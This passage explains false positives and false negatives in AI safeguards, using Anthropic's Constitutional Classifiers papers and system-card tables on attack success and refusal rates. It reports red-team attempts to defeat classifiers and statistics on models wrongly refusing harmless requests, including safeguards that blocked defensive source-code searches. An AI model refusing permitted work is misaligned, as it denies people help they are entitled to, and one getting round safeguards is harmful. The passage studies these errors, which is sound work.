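Developers of AI models can measure both false positives and false negatives on a much larger scale. They use classifiers to block requests for help with dangerous tasks, such as making chemical or biological weapons. Each wrongly blocked request inconveniences someone with a legitimate question.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of its first such system, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, and that the rise in refusals on real traffic was not statistically significant. The company later gave that rise as 0.38%, which would be 3,800 more refusals per million requests. A rise that is not statistically significant in one test can still affect many people.

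The paper on the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports both kinds of error for four systems. Anthropic asked people to try to defeat the safeguards and obtain harmful answers to eight questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of them.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
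|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, with separate checks on the request and the answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final design, which also uses signals from inside the protected model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

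Letting one classifier read the request and answer together reduced both rates, as one would expect from a repair that gives the classifier more information. The final design refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage system before it but had a lower vulnerability rate.

The vulnerability rates are less certain than the refusal rates because they are based on very few successful attacks, while the refusal rates are based on large amounts of traffic. The comparison between the previous and final designs is encouraging but inconclusive. If both were equally easy to defeat, and each query had an independent chance of success, a result at least as favourable to the final design would still occur about 15% of the time.

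Anthropic ran the final design in shadow on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated cases. False positives are acceptable in the first stage because it only passes them on to the second, but the second stage, like the steam recogniser in the previous section, cannot correct a miss by the first. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, with a first stage that looks for high-risk topics.

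Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, down 87% from the first system's 0.38%. The underlying paper counts all refused queries, including any that deserved refusal, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused. The drop is about a third, rather than 87%, when measured against the version of the previous design that Cunningham and colleagues tested themselves.

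Two classifiers with the same refusal rate on ordinary traffic can have different false positive rates on other kinds of requests. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, the classifier that reads the model's internal signals flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others did.

A model can also refuse requests itself, without a separate classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, measures this with the production safeguards switched off. Anthropic's own staff ran the tests, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. One set contains harmful requests, and the other contains requests on sensitive subjects that the model should answer. The table covers the models alone and the versions on claude.ai, which are given extra written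 instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests it helped with, alone | Harmless requests refused, alone | Harmful requests it helped with, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 1.49% | 0.49% |

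Compared with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 alone wrongly refused 26 fewer of every 10,000 harmless requests and helped with 112 more of every 10,000 harmful ones. If 1 sensitive request in 1,000 were harmful, Opus 5 would avoid about 230 wrong refusals for each additional harmful answer. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the harmful answer contains. Anthropic attributes the increase in harmful answers mainly to conversations about illegal drugs and disordered eating, in which the model sometimes gave too much practical detail.

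The website's instructions move every model in the table in the opposite direction, towards fewer harmful answers and more wrong refusals. But reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other. Tested alone, Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on both.

New models have also done well on harmful requests but worse on harmless ones, or the reverse. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that, in tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. In a September card, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent models.

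Scores from different cards are not directly comparable, because Anthropic updates the test requests. The lower scores in 2026 therefore do not show that newer models are worse. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an earlier card, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on harmful requests and calls the test saturated, meaning it is too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported the older models' results on the updated test, so scores within the table can be compared fairly.

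The same card describes a deliberate cut in false positives. The safeguards on Fable 5 had blocked people from searching source code for security flaws, which programmers do to make their own software safer. For Opus 5, Anthropic permitted this but continued to block similar searches of compiled programs, which attackers more often carry out. In Anthropic's tests, the new safeguards blocked significantly less defensive work and still caught nearly as many harmful requests as before.

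Anthropic used a language model to decide which sessions in its sample of real traffic were purely defensive. If that model and the safeguards make the same mistakes, the measurement will miss them, so human reviewers should check some of the model's decisions. Outside firms also tested the safeguards on an earlier version of Opus 5. One completed one harmful task in about 100 hours, and two others completed none. The firms used the same tasks as for Fable 5, so the two models' results can be compared, but these tests cannot detect a weakness that appears only in other tasks.
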